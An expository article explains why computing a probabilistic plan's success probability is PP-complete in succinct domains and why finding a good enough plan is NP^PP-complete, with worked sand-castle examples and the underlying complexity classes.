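# How hard it is to compute a plan's probability of success

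## Plans with uncertain effects and the classes used to measure difficulty

Probabilistic planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions whose effects are uncertain. A plan made of such actions reaches its goal only with some probability, and checking the plan means computing that probability. This takes only basic arithmetic when there are a few states, but it becomes very hard when the model describes its states by variables and rules, as a model with billions of states must. For models described this way, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a fixed plan has a probability of success above a given threshold is complete for a class of problems called PP. Deciding whether a good enough plan of limited length exists is complete for NP^PP, which is probably a larger class.

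These classes come from computational complexity theory, which measures a problem's difficulty by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. The results matter to anyone who must approve or reject a plan based on a risk figure, because they help show whether anyone could have computed that figure exactly. All the probabilities are defined within a given model, and computation on the model cannot establish whether it fits the world.

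### Domains, plans and success

A probabilistic planning domain consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of actions, a transition function t and a set of goal states. The number t(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Littman and colleagues assume that whoever carries out the plan always knows the current state, so only the effects of actions are uncertain.

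Their example is building a sand castle on a beach. There are four states, depending on whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. At the start there is neither, and every state with a castle is a goal state. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2 and changes nothing if a moat is already there. Erecting the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, since the moat is meant to keep off the waves. If there is a moat and the attempt fails, it destroys the moat with probability 1/2. Once the castle stands, neither action removes it.

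A totally ordered plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which the agent carries out in order whatever happens. Take the plan dig, dig, erect. Exactly three courses of events end with a castle:

- The first dig works, the second changes nothing, and the castle goes up behind a moat: 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The first dig fails, the second works, and the castle goes up behind a moat: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.
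- Both digs fail and the castle goes up anyway: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16.

They add up to 7/16, or 0.4375. A shorter calculation uses the fact that two digs leave a moat with probability 3/4, which gives 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

The probability of a course of events s₀, s₁, …, s_k under actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(k−1) is the product of its transition probabilities t(s_i, a_i, s_(i+1)). A plan's success probability, also called its value, is the sum of these products over all courses of events in which the plan ends in a goal state.

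A plan may also branch on what happens. For example, the builder could dig until there is a moat, stopping after three digs at most, and then erect the castle. The moat gets built with probability 7/8, so the plan succeeds with probability 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.46875, and it takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 digs on average. Littman and colleagues report both figures for their branching plan, and note that it succeeds more often than dig, dig, erect while taking fewer actions on average. The fixed sequence dig, dig, dig, erect would succeed just as often, since digging beside a finished moat does no harm, so branching here only reduces the average number of digs. In general, though, a good branching plan will often succeed more frequently than any fixed sequence. A plan that can also loop can keep trying until the castle stands, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

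### Flat and succinct domains

Listing courses of events soon becomes tedious, because their number can multiply at every step. There is a way round the list. Keep one number for each state, the probability of being in that state now, and update all the numbers after each action. Here is the calculation for the five-step plan dig, dig, erect, dig, erect, with the two castle states merged into one column:

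| After this step | No moat, no castle | Moat, no castle | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dig | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Erect | 3/8 | 3/16 | 7/16 |
| Dig | 3/16 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| Erect | 15/64 | 3/32 | 43/64 |

The plan succeeds with probability 43/64, or 0.671875. Moving the third dig before the first attempt at the castle lowers the probability to 0.65625, because a dig after a failed attempt can replace a moat that the attempt destroyed.

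With N states, each update takes at most N² multiplications. Whether that is a lot depends on how the modeller represents the domain. A flat domain lists every state and has an N × N table of transition probabilities for each action. If such a model is small enough to store, the updates are feasible too, because the work per step is proportional to the size of one table.

A succinct domain describes states with Boolean variables, and n variables can represent up to 2^n states. The sand castle domain has two variables and four states, while twenty variables give up to about a million states. A domain with a hundred independent components, each either working or broken, has about 1.3 × 10^30 states. Nobody could write out its flat version, but the succinct version may fit on a few pages.

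The saving comes from describing an action by its effect on one variable at a time. Littman and colleagues do this with a decision tree for each variable under each action. The castle's tree for the erect action first tests whether the castle already stands. If it does, it stays. If not, the action builds it with probability 1/2 when there is a moat and 1/4 when there is none. The moat's tree comes second and may use the castle's new value. An existing moat survives for certain if the castle has just gone up, with probability 1/2 if the attempt failed, and with probability 3/4 if the castle already stood. The probability of a whole transition is the product of the probabilities for each variable. For example, starting with a moat and no castle, the castle fails with probability 1/2 and the moat then collapses with probability 1/2, so the chance of ending with neither is 1/4.

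A two-stage Bayesian network presents the same information in a diagram. Each variable appears once before the action and once after it. Arrows run to each new value from the variables that influence it, and a small table gives its probabilities. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, compared several such notations and showed that a problem in any one of them can be converted into any other with at most polynomial growth in size. The choice of notation therefore does not affect the results on difficulty.

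In a succinct domain, a computer can still easily simulate an action by using random numbers to set the variables one at a time, and it can multiply to find the probability of any single transition or course of events. Adding up the probabilities of courses of events becomes infeasible because there may be exponentially many of them, and the table that avoids listing them may itself need 2^n columns.

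### Two decision problems

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, so they add a threshold θ to the problem. Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding, given a domain, a plan and θ, whether the plan succeeds with probability greater than θ. The plan dig, dig, erect succeeds with probability 0.4375, so the answer is yes at θ = 0.43 and no at θ = 0.4375, where the two are equal.

Plan existence is the problem of deciding, for a given domain, threshold θ and size bound z, whether some plan with z steps succeeds with probability greater than θ. On the beach there are eight fixed sequences of three actions. The best is to attempt the castle three times without digging, which succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 0.578125. Dig, erect, erect comes next at 0.5625, and dig, dig, erect ties for fourth place. For fixed sequences with z = 3, the answer is therefore yes at θ = 0.57 and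 no at θ = 0.58. Trying every sequence is practical when there are eight, but not with ten actions and twenty steps, which give 10^20 sequences.

Littman and colleagues bound the plan's size by the length of the domain's description. Without such a bound, the only plans good enough might be exponentially long, and knowing that one exists would be of little use if nobody could write it down.

### P, NP and coNP

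The class P contains the yes/no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Plan evaluation in flat domains is in P because the table method above runs in polynomial time.

NP contains the problems in which every yes has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability. A CNF formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which is a disjunction of variables or their negations, such as

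F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃).

Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true may take a long search, but checking a given assignment is quick. For example, setting all three variables to true satisfies F. In coNP, it is the no answers that always have short proofs. Deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment is in coNP, since one satisfying assignment proves the answer is no.

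A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, so that a fast program for it would yield fast programs for all of them. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first NP-complete problems in the early 1970s, and Cook's was satisfiability (Fortnow and Homer, 2002, *A Short History of Computational Complexity*). Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

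### PP and the small margin

PP stands for probabilistic polynomial time. Gill (1977) defined it in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines*, along with other classes of problems that machines making random choices can recognise in polynomial time, and compared these classes with NP. A problem belongs to PP if some polynomial-time randomised program accepts an input on more than half of its random runs exactly when the correct answer for that input is yes.

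The standard PP-complete problem is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a CNF formula. The randomised program for it picks an assignment at random and accepts if it satisfies the formula. Four of the eight assignments to the formula F above satisfy it, which is exactly half, so the answer is no.

Despite its name, PP allows randomised algorithms that are impractical, as a proof that PP contains NP shows. Given a formula with n variables, a program picks an assignment at random, accepts if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise accepts or rejects on the toss of a fair coin. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the program accepts with probability exactly 1/2. If it has exactly one, the program accepts with probability 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1). The definition of PP treats these as different answers, so the program counts as a PP solution to satisfiability.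 With fifty variables, however, the difference is less than one part in 10^15. Even over a billion runs, about half would accept in either case, and the number of runs needed to detect the difference grows exponentially with n.

Practical randomised algorithms accept with a probability well away from 1/2. The textbook chapter *Stochastic Choices* traces Gill's interest to the primality tests of Rabin and of Solovay and Strassen, which are usable in practice. The class BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) describes such methods. The lecture notes *CSCI 541* (2023) define it by a constant ε above zero: the program accepts with probability at least 1/2 + ε when the answer is yes and at most 1/2 − ε when it is no. Because ε does not shrink as inputs grow, repeating the program and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error exponentially. PP does not require this constant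 gap, so a plan with a success probability of exactly 1/2 and one with a slightly higher probability require different answers at θ = 1/2, however little the difference would matter to the person using the plan.

### Counting and #P

#P is a class of counting problems, whose answers are numbers. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, introduced it by imagining a nondeterministic machine with an extra device that "magically" prints how many of the machine's possible runs accept. The leading example is #SAT, or model counting: how many assignments satisfy a given formula? For F the count is 4. Fortnow, in *Counting Complexity*, describes NP in the same terms, as the class of problems in which one needs to know only whether such a count is above zero. In PP one needs to know whether it exceeds half the total.

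Counting the solutions to a problem can be hard even when finding one is easy. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, but Valiant notes that counting the satisfying assignments of such a formula is #P-complete. His main theorem concerns a less artificial case, in which n workers must fill n jobs and each worker can do only some of them. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a complete assignment of workers to jobs exists. Counting the complete assignments is equivalent to computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which Valiant proved is #P-complete.

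A plan's probability of success can be found by counting outcomes. Suppose a separate fair coin decides each dig, and two more decide the attempt to erect the castle, which succeeds with a moat if the first of the two lands heads and without a moat only if both do. Four coins can land in sixteen ways, and dig, dig, erect produces a castle in seven of them, which gives the same 7/16 as before. In a succinct domain there may be many coins, and the number of ways they can land is exponential in the number of coins.

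Plan evaluation only compares a plan's probability of success with a threshold θ, but anyone who can do this quickly for any threshold can also find the exact probability. They can start at one half, move to a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. If the probability is a fraction with denominator 2^m, about m comparisons determine it exactly. Littman and colleagues therefore treat PP and #P as equally powerful when used as subroutines.

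### Oracles, NP^PP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists call such a subroutine an oracle. A program with an oracle can get the correct answer to any question of a certain kind in a single step. Oracles are hypothetical, and theorists use them to measure how much a fast solution to one problem would help with others. They write the oracle as an exponent, so P^#P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program could solve with instant access to exact counts.

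NP^PP is the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. Its model problem is E-MAJSAT, which Littman and colleagues introduced and proved complete for the class. Given a CNF formula and a number k, the task is to decide whether the first k variables can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula. For the formula F, the answer depends on k. With k = 1, the answer is no, because either value of x₁ leaves exactly half of the four remaining settings satisfying F. With k = 2, the answer is yes, because making x₁ and x₂ both false satisfies F whatever x₃ is. Plan existence is similar in that the planner chooses the plan and chance determines what happens when it is carried out.

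PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Deciding who wins a position in Hex, on boards of any size, is a typical PSPACE-complete problem. Littman found another in planning: deciding whether a successful plan exists when the plan can take only polynomially many steps but its written description can be any size. PP lies inside PSPACE because a program can go through all assignments one at a time, reuse the same memory for each, and keep a running count.

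The known containments form a chain:

P ⊆ NP and coNP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is the only one of these classes proved to differ from P. The others could equal P, though few specialists believe they do. So a completeness result for one of the others shows that a problem is hard only if that class differs from P. Completeness results also concern only the worst case, so particular plans, or whole families of them, may still be easy to evaluate.

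### Toda's theorem

In 1991, Seinosuke Toda proved that exact counting is powerful enough for a polynomial-time program with access to exact counts to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy (PH ⊆ P^#P). The polynomial hierarchy (PH) is a series of classes, each built from the one below, that begins with P, then NP, then NP with an oracle for NP. A typical problem in the class above NP is to decide whether some setting of one group of variables makes a formula true under every setting of another group. Each higher class adds one more alternation between "some" and "every".

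Fortnow (2009), in *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem*, gives a short argument in two stages. It starts from Valiant and Vazirani's earlier randomised procedure for turning a formula into a list of other formulas. If the original has no satisfying assignment, neither does any formula on the list. If it has at least one, then with high probability some formula on the list has exactly one. Since one is odd, an oracle that reveals only whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd or even is enough to detect satisfiability, with a small chance of error. Known results extend this from NP to every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

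The second stage replaces both the randomness and the odd-or-even oracle with exact counting. It uses the polynomial 3m² − 2m³, which, when applied repeatedly, turns any even number into a multiple of a large power of two and any odd number into one more than such a multiple. If we apply it this way to the count for each of the exponentially many random choices and add up the results, the total's remainder on division by a suitable power of two is the number of random choices that gave an odd count.

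In this argument, the answer comes from the low-order digits of that total, which an estimate leaves out, so the argument does not show that approximate counts have the same power. Computing the success probability of a plan in a succinct domain is #P-hard, so a fast exact method that worked for every such plan would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly, and the hierarchy would collapse to P. Fortnow notes that complexity theorists generally believe the hierarchy is infinite.

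## Proof that checking a plan against a threshold is PP-complete

Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk proved that plan evaluation in succinct domains is PP-complete in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (1997). They published a longer proof a year later, as Theorem 3 of the journal paper that contains the sand castle example. The theorem covers totally ordered plans and also acyclic plans, which may branch on what happens but never return to an earlier step. The proof has two parts, hardness for PP and membership in PP.

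### Hardness: one action that evaluates a formula

Since every problem in PP reduces to MAJSAT, it is enough to turn each instance of MAJSAT into a question about a plan. Given a CNF formula with n variables and m clauses, Littman and colleagues build a domain with a single action, called evaluate, and n + m + 2 Boolean variables: one for each variable of the formula, one for each clause, and two called "satisfied" and "done". All of them are false at the start, and the goal states are those in which "satisfied" is true.

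The evaluate action sets the variables in a fixed order, and each decision tree may use the values that earlier trees have just produced:

1. Each of the formula's variables becomes true with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Each clause variable becomes true if at least one variable or negated variable in that clause is now true.
3. "Satisfied" becomes true if every clause variable is true.
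4. "Done" becomes true, which prevents a second use of the action. This only matters when the authors reuse the domain to study plan existence.

Chance enters only at the first stage, and everything after it is ordinary logic. Each of the 2^n assignments comes up with probability 1/2^n, and the action reaches the goal exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The plan that carries out evaluate once therefore has

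success probability = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^n.

The plan's probability of success is greater than 1/2 exactly when the answer to the MAJSAT question is yes. The decision trees together are about as long as the formula, so a program can write out the domain quickly, which completes the reduction.

The formula F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) has three variables and two clauses, so its domain has seven variables and 128 states. The action can lead to eight of them, each with probability 1/8:

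| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ or not x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | false | no |
| false | true | true | false | true | no |
| false | true | false | false | true | no |
| false | false | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | true | true | yes |

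The plan succeeds with probability 4/8. At θ = 1/2 the answer is no, because plan evaluation requires a probability greater than θ. With three variables, each satisfying assignment adds 1/8 to the probability, so one more would change the answer. If we add x₂ to the second clause to get (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the assignment in the second row also satisfies the formula. The probability rises to 5/8 and the answer becomes yes.

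In their 1997 paper, Goldsmith and colleagues instead ask whether the plan succeeds with probability at least θ, so the plan for F passes their test. This difference doesn't affect the complexity class. The probability here is a multiple of 1/8, so "at least 1/2" is equivalent to "greater than 7/16", and a similar small shift of the threshold works in larger domains.

### The difficulty lies in the domain

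The proof uses a plan with one step, no branches and no alternatives, so limiting plans to a few steps would not make them easy to check in every domain. The rest of the construction is also simple. The start state is known, the goal depends on one variable, the threshold is 1/2, and the only probabilities in the decision trees are 0, 1/2 and 1. The problem is hard because a short description of the action can make the goal depend in a complicated way on many independent random events.

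*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore 2004) gives a proof in which no action has more than two possible outcomes, so the hardness doesn't depend on letting one action have 2^n. Each of the formula's n variables has an action that adds either the variable or its negation to a list, with equal probability. A plan that takes these n actions in order builds a complete random assignment, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. The expected reward is again the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n.

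The construction in the 1997 paper lies between these two. It has a single action, which the agent takes twice. The first time, the agent moves at random to one of 2^n states, one for each assignment. The second time, it moves to an accepting state if the assignment satisfies the formula and to a rejecting state if it doesn't. The proof therefore works whether a domain resolves its uncertainty all at once or a little at a time.

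### Membership: a tree of equally likely runs

To show that plan evaluation is in PP, Littman and colleagues turn any succinct domain and acyclic plan into a tree of equally likely runs. Hardness alone would allow the problem to be much harder than anything in PP.

The root of the tree is labelled with the start state and the plan's first step. Let b be the number of binary digits needed to write every transition probability exactly. If the action at a node leads to state s′ with probability ν, the node gets ν × 2^b children labelled with s′ and the plan's next step. Each node then has 2^b equally likely children. If a branch of the plan ends early, we extend it with idle steps so that every path has length h. The tree has 2^(bh) leaves, and the fraction of them labelled with goal states is the plan's success probability.

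In the beach example, b = 2 is enough for the plan dig, dig, erect because every transition probability is a multiple of 1/4. The tree has 4³ = 64 leaves. The three courses of events that end with a castle account for 16, 8 and 4 leaves, or 28 in total, so the probability of success is 28/64, the same 7/16 as before.

A randomised program can follow a single path through this tree without building all of it. It tosses coins to set the domain's variables one after another, looks up the plan's next step, and accepts if it ends in a goal state. The program runs in polynomial time, and its probability of accepting equals the plan's probability of success. This meets the definition of PP for θ = 1/2.

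For other thresholds, Littman and colleagues add dummy branches that accept or reject in the right proportions. One way to do it is to begin with a fair coin. On heads, the program simulates the plan. On tails, it ignores the plan and accepts with probability 1 − θ. If the plan succeeds with probability p, the program accepts with probability

p/2 + (1 − θ)/2,

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when p is greater than θ. If θ has too many digits for the coin tosses to reproduce, we can round it down to the nearest multiple of 1/2^(bh). This never changes the answer, because p is itself such a multiple.

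In the beach example with θ = 0.43, rounding down gives 27/64, so 37 of the 64 dummy leaves accept. Adding the 28 leaves that end in a castle gives 65 out of 128, just over half, so the answer is yes. At θ = 0.4375, which is 28/64, only 36 dummy leaves accept. The total is then 64 out of 128, exactly half, so the answer is no.

### Conditions on the theorem

The membership proof works only if the probabilities in the domain have at most polynomially many binary digits. A program that tosses q fair coins can produce only events whose probabilities are multiples of 1/2^q, so it could not reproduce a probability with exponentially many digits. Goldsmith and colleagues describe each action by a circuit of logic gates that outputs its transition probabilities in binary, so a probability never has more digits than the circuit has gates. Other circuit notations can express probabilities with exponentially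 many digits, and Littman and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for those notations.

In practice, the condition means that the modeller has to round probabilities such as 1/3, which usually has a negligible effect. Suppose a domain has a hundred variables, a plan has fifty steps, and the modeller rounds every probability in the decision trees to forty binary digits. Each rounding shifts the plan's success probability by at most 1/2^41, and any course of events involves at most 5,000 roundings, so the total shift is under three parts in a billion. This can change the answer only if the plan's success probability was already that close to the threshold.

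The plan must also finish within a polynomial number of steps. An acyclic plan with its steps listed one by one always does, because it never repeats a step. A plan with loops may run for exponentially many steps, and evaluating such plans in succinct domains is PSPACE-complete.

Within these limits, the problem stays in PP even for fairly elaborate plans. Littman and colleagues extend the theorem to compact plans, whose steps are encoded by Boolean variables in the same way as the domain's states. A compact plan may have exponentially many possible steps, as long as each run goes through at most polynomially many. The extension also covers plans that choose their next step at random. The tree argument still works, because the program only has to find the next step and toss a few more coins.

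### From the threshold to the exact probability

A reviewer often wants the probability itself, for example to compare two plans. The exact value is a multiple of 1/2^(bh), so the repeated halving described earlier finds it after at most bh + 1 threshold questions. For dig, dig, erect, the probability is k/64 for some whole number k between 0 and 64, and six questions are enough:

| Is the probability greater than | Answer | Remaining values of k |
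|---|---|---|
| 32/64 | no | 0 to 32 |
| 16/64 | yes | 17 to 32 |
| 24/64 | yes | 25 to 32 |
| 28/64 | no | 25 to 28 |
| 26/64 | yes | 27 or 28 |
| 27/64 | yes | 28 |

In the domain with a hundred variables, fifty steps and forty-digit probabilities, a transition probability is a product of one entry for each variable, so it can have 4,000 binary digits. Over fifty steps, the plan's success probability can have 200,000 digits, so finding them all takes about 200,000 questions. A computer could easily handle that many if each answer came quickly.

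Computing the exact value is #P-hard because multiplying the success probability of a formula's one-step plan by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments. For F, this is 1/2 × 8 = 4. A fast method for computing exact success probabilities would therefore also be a fast method for model counting. Computing a success probability also reduces to counting, because the tree expresses any plan's success probability as the number of accepting runs divided by 2^(bh).

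Some ordinary questions about reliability have the same form as the formulas in these proofs. Suppose a plant has many components, each with an even chance of surviving a storm. The plan is to start the plant afterwards, and it succeeds if every safety function on a list still has at least one working component that can perform it. In the corresponding formula, each safety function is a clause and no variable is negated. Valiant proved that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete, so computing the exact probability of a successful start is #P-hard.

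Checking only whether a plan's probability of success is above a threshold is still hard in the worst case. But for some restricted types of formula, the threshold question is easy even though exact counting is hard.

Checking a plan would be easier if its author could attach a short proof that it is good enough, such as a list of successful courses of events whose probabilities add up to more than θ. In the beach example with θ = 0.3, the two most likely successful courses are enough, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. But in the domain built from a formula with a hundred variables, every course of events has probability 1/2^100, so a list that passes θ = 1/2 would need more than 2^99 entries.

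Some plans that beat their threshold probably have no short proof of this that a program could check in polynomial time. If every such plan had one, plan evaluation would belong to NP. Since plan evaluation is PP-complete, PP would then equal NP. Because coNP lies inside PP, NP would also equal coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. So in general a reviewer can't expect to replace the calculation by checking someone else's short proof.

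### Why flat domains are easy

In a flat domain, a computer can find the exact success probability by working backwards from the end of the plan. The method in Littman and colleagues' Theorem 1 treats the state and the current plan step as a pair, so that it also handles plans that branch. Let π(v) be the action at plan step v, and let δ(v, s′) be the step that follows if the action leads to state s′. Let p(s, v, k) be the probability of being in a goal state after k more moves, starting from state s and step v. Then

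p(s, v, 0) = 1 if s is a goal state, and 0 otherwise;

p(s, v, k+1) = Σ over s′ of t(s, π(v), s′) × p(s′, δ(v, s′), k).

Once the plan has ended, the pair stays the same and p no longer changes. If the plan has m steps, its success probability is p(s₀, v₀, m), where v₀ is the first step.

For example, in the branching plan from the beach, the builder digs until there is a moat, up to three times, and then erects the castle. At the last step, the chance of success is 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without one. Just before the third dig there is no moat yet, and the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Before the second dig it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 7/16, and before the first it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 7/16 = 15/32. This equals the 0.46875 found earlier by adding up the possible outcomes.

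An acyclic plan never returns to a step, so we can go through its steps in reverse order and calculate the chance of success for each pair of a state and a step only once. Each calculation is a sum over the possible next states. With a thousand states and fifty steps, this takes about fifty million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

Littman and colleagues classify the problem more precisely by proving it complete for PL, or probabilistic logspace. This class is the counterpart of PP for machines whose working memory, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. PL lies inside P, and many processors working in parallel can solve its problems very quickly.

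The proof for flat domains resembles the one for PP, but it simulates a probabilistic machine with only logarithmic memory. The machine's configuration at any moment consists of its memory contents and the positions of its reading heads. With so little memory, there are only polynomially many configurations, so a flat domain can list them all. The domain has one action, which advances the machine by a step. A plan that repeats this action enough times has a probability of success equal to the machine's probability of accepting. A polynomial-time machine has exponentially many possible configurations, which only a succinct domain can describe in polynomial space.

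The proof that the problem is in PL multiplies all the transition probabilities by a power of two to make them integers. The recursion then amounts to raising an integer matrix to a power, and earlier work shows that comparing the result with a threshold is in PL.

The recursion computes the exact probability of success for any acyclic plan whose steps are listed one by one, provided the domain has few enough states to list. Rewriting a succinct domain as a flat one doesn't avoid the PP-completeness result, because the flat table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

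### Policies, rewards and partial observation

Many models assign rewards or penalties to states instead of marking some of them as goals. These models are called Markov decision processes, and a rule for choosing actions in one is called a policy. In *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) studied how hard it is to evaluate a policy, and to decide whether a good enough one exists, when the process runs for a limited time. They varied how much of the state the agent can observe, how succinct the model is, what kind of policy the agent follows, and how many actions there are relative to the number of states. In almost every case, they proved the problem complete for a known complexity class.

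*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), an earlier version of this work, has results ranging from classes even smaller than PL up to exponential space, where problems are provably intractable. It also reports that evaluating the median or average policy may be intractable, so finding the best policy isn't the only task that can be hard.

Liberatore notes that Mundhenk and colleagues left open the complexity of evaluating policies in succinct models when the agent observes the whole state. Littman and colleagues had already dealt with this case for plans, and Liberatore's proof covers policies written as circuits, including those that depend on the whole history. Deciding whether a policy's expected total reward exceeds a number k is again PP-complete if the number of steps is at most polynomial. The problem is in PP because the expected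 reward is a sum over possible sequences of states, and a program can quickly compute each term, which is the probability of a sequence multiplied by the reward of its last state. Checking a plan's expected loss against a threshold is therefore as hard for a reviewer as checking its probability of failure.

Partial observation makes little difference to how hard it is to evaluate a fixed plan. A totally ordered plan doesn't depend on the state, so the hardness proof applies whether the agent can see everything or nothing. Littman and colleagues point out that their results carry over to partially observable domains, because the decisions in their plans need not depend on the full state. Partial observation matters much more when the task is to find a good plan.

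How the policy is written affects the difficulty more than what the agent can observe. Mundhenk (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* that computing the expected reward of a partially observable process under a small policy (one with a short description) is PP-complete.

A short policy can cause this difficulty even when the domain has few states. In a flat domain with four states (heads, tails, success and failure), suppose the agent tosses a coin n times and records the results. A short program then treats the record as an assignment to the n variables of a formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the agent takes an action that leads to success, and otherwise one that leads to failure. The probability of success is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, as it was for the evaluate action.

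This is consistent with the result for flat domains, because that result applies to plans whose steps are all listed. Listing this policy's steps might require a separate step for each of exponentially many records. So if a policy is software that bases its decisions on everything that has happened so far, a reviewer may have a complete list of the system's states and still be unable to compute its risk exactly.

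## Proof that finding a good enough plan is NP^PP-complete

The proofs so far concern evaluating a given plan. A planner has to search for a plan, as does a reviewer who wants to know whether a safer one exists. Littman and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that plan existence in succinct domains is NP^PP-complete for both totally ordered and acyclic plans.

### Membership: guess a plan, then evaluate it

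A nondeterministic program guesses a plan with z steps, which takes polynomial time because z is at most the length of the domain's description. It then uses a PP oracle to check whether the plan succeeds with probability greater than θ, and accepts if it does. Some run accepts exactly when a good enough plan exists, so the problem is in NP^PP.

The size bound makes the guess possible, but it can exclude the best plans. Liberatore proves that some succinct domains have no optimal policy of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. In his domain, the agent generates a random formula, one literal at a time, then has to declare it satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The domain then draws a random assignment to the formula's n variables. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random assignment satisfies the formula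 and 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward for "satisfiable" is 1 if the formula has no satisfying assignment, and at least 3 − 1/2^n if it has one. An optimal policy has to give the correct answer for every formula, so a short optimal policy would give a small circuit that solves satisfiability.

### Hardness: the planner sets some variables and chance sets the rest

The reduction starts from E-MAJSAT. Given a CNF formula with n variables and m clauses, and a number k, Littman and colleagues keep the n + m + 2 Boolean variables of the "evaluate" construction, all false at the start, but change the actions:

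- For each of the first k variables, an action set-x_i makes x_i true.
- The evaluate action leaves those k variables alone and gives random values to the other n − k. It then works out the clauses and the formula as before, and makes "done" true.

The goal states are those in which "satisfied" and "done" are both true, and the threshold is 1/2. A useful plan sets the variables it needs to be true, leaves the others false, and then evaluates. This takes at most k + 1 steps, and

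success probability = (number of settings of the other variables that satisfy the formula) / 2^(n−k).

A plan therefore beats the threshold exactly when its choice of the first k variables makes most settings of the rest satisfy the formula.

For example, take k = 2 and the formula

G = (x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃ or x₄).

The domain has nine variables and three actions. The planner has four choices:

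| Plan | What remains of G | Satisfying settings of x₃ and x₄ | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluate | x₃ | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| set-x₁, evaluate | x₃ or x₄ | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| set-x₂, evaluate | x₃ and x₄ | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| set-x₁, set-x₂, evaluate | x₄ | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

Only the plan "set-x₁, evaluate" passes the threshold of 1/2, so the answer is yes. If all four variables were set at random, the answer to MAJSAT would be no, because only eight of the sixteen assignments satisfy G.

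Because of the variable "done", no action after the first evaluation can make "satisfied" true. For the earlier formula F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) with k = 1, one evaluation succeeds with probability exactly 1/2, so the answer to E-MAJSAT is no. Without "done", a branching plan could evaluate F, stop if it came out true, and otherwise evaluate again. That plan would succeed with probability 3/4, so the answer would wrongly be yes.

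This is also why the reduction works for acyclic plans. Nothing uncertain happens before the evaluation, so there is nothing for a plan to branch on, and branching afterwards can't improve the result.

Liberatore gives a second reduction from E-MAJSAT that again builds the assignment as a list, one variable at a time. The agent now has two actions for each variable in the first group, so it can choose between the variable and its negation, while chance still decides the remaining variables. His theorem covers policies written as circuits of bounded size.

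### Why E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete

E-MAJSAT belongs to NP^PP because a program can guess the first k variables and then ask one MAJSAT question about the rest. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove its hardness in an appendix to their paper. A program in NP^PP may ask its oracle many questions, and each question may depend on earlier answers. The proof relies on a 1991 result by Jacobo Torán, which allows us to rearrange any such program so that each run

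1. guesses a string of bits s,
2. computes a formula q_s without any further guessing, and
3. accepts if the answer to MAJSAT for q_s is yes.

One oracle query is enough because the program can guess all the oracle's answers in advance and then check them together with a single PP computation.

There may be exponentially many formulas q_s, one for each guess s, and the proof combines them into a single formula φ. As in Cook's proof for satisfiability, logical conditions describe the program's computation. The variables y₁, …, y_k of φ stand for the bits of s, and z₁, …, z_l for the variables of q_s. The conditions ensure that when the y variables are set to s, φ has the same truth value as q_s for every setting of the z variables. Therefore, some run of the program accepts exactly when some setting of the y variables makes φ true for most settings of the z variables.

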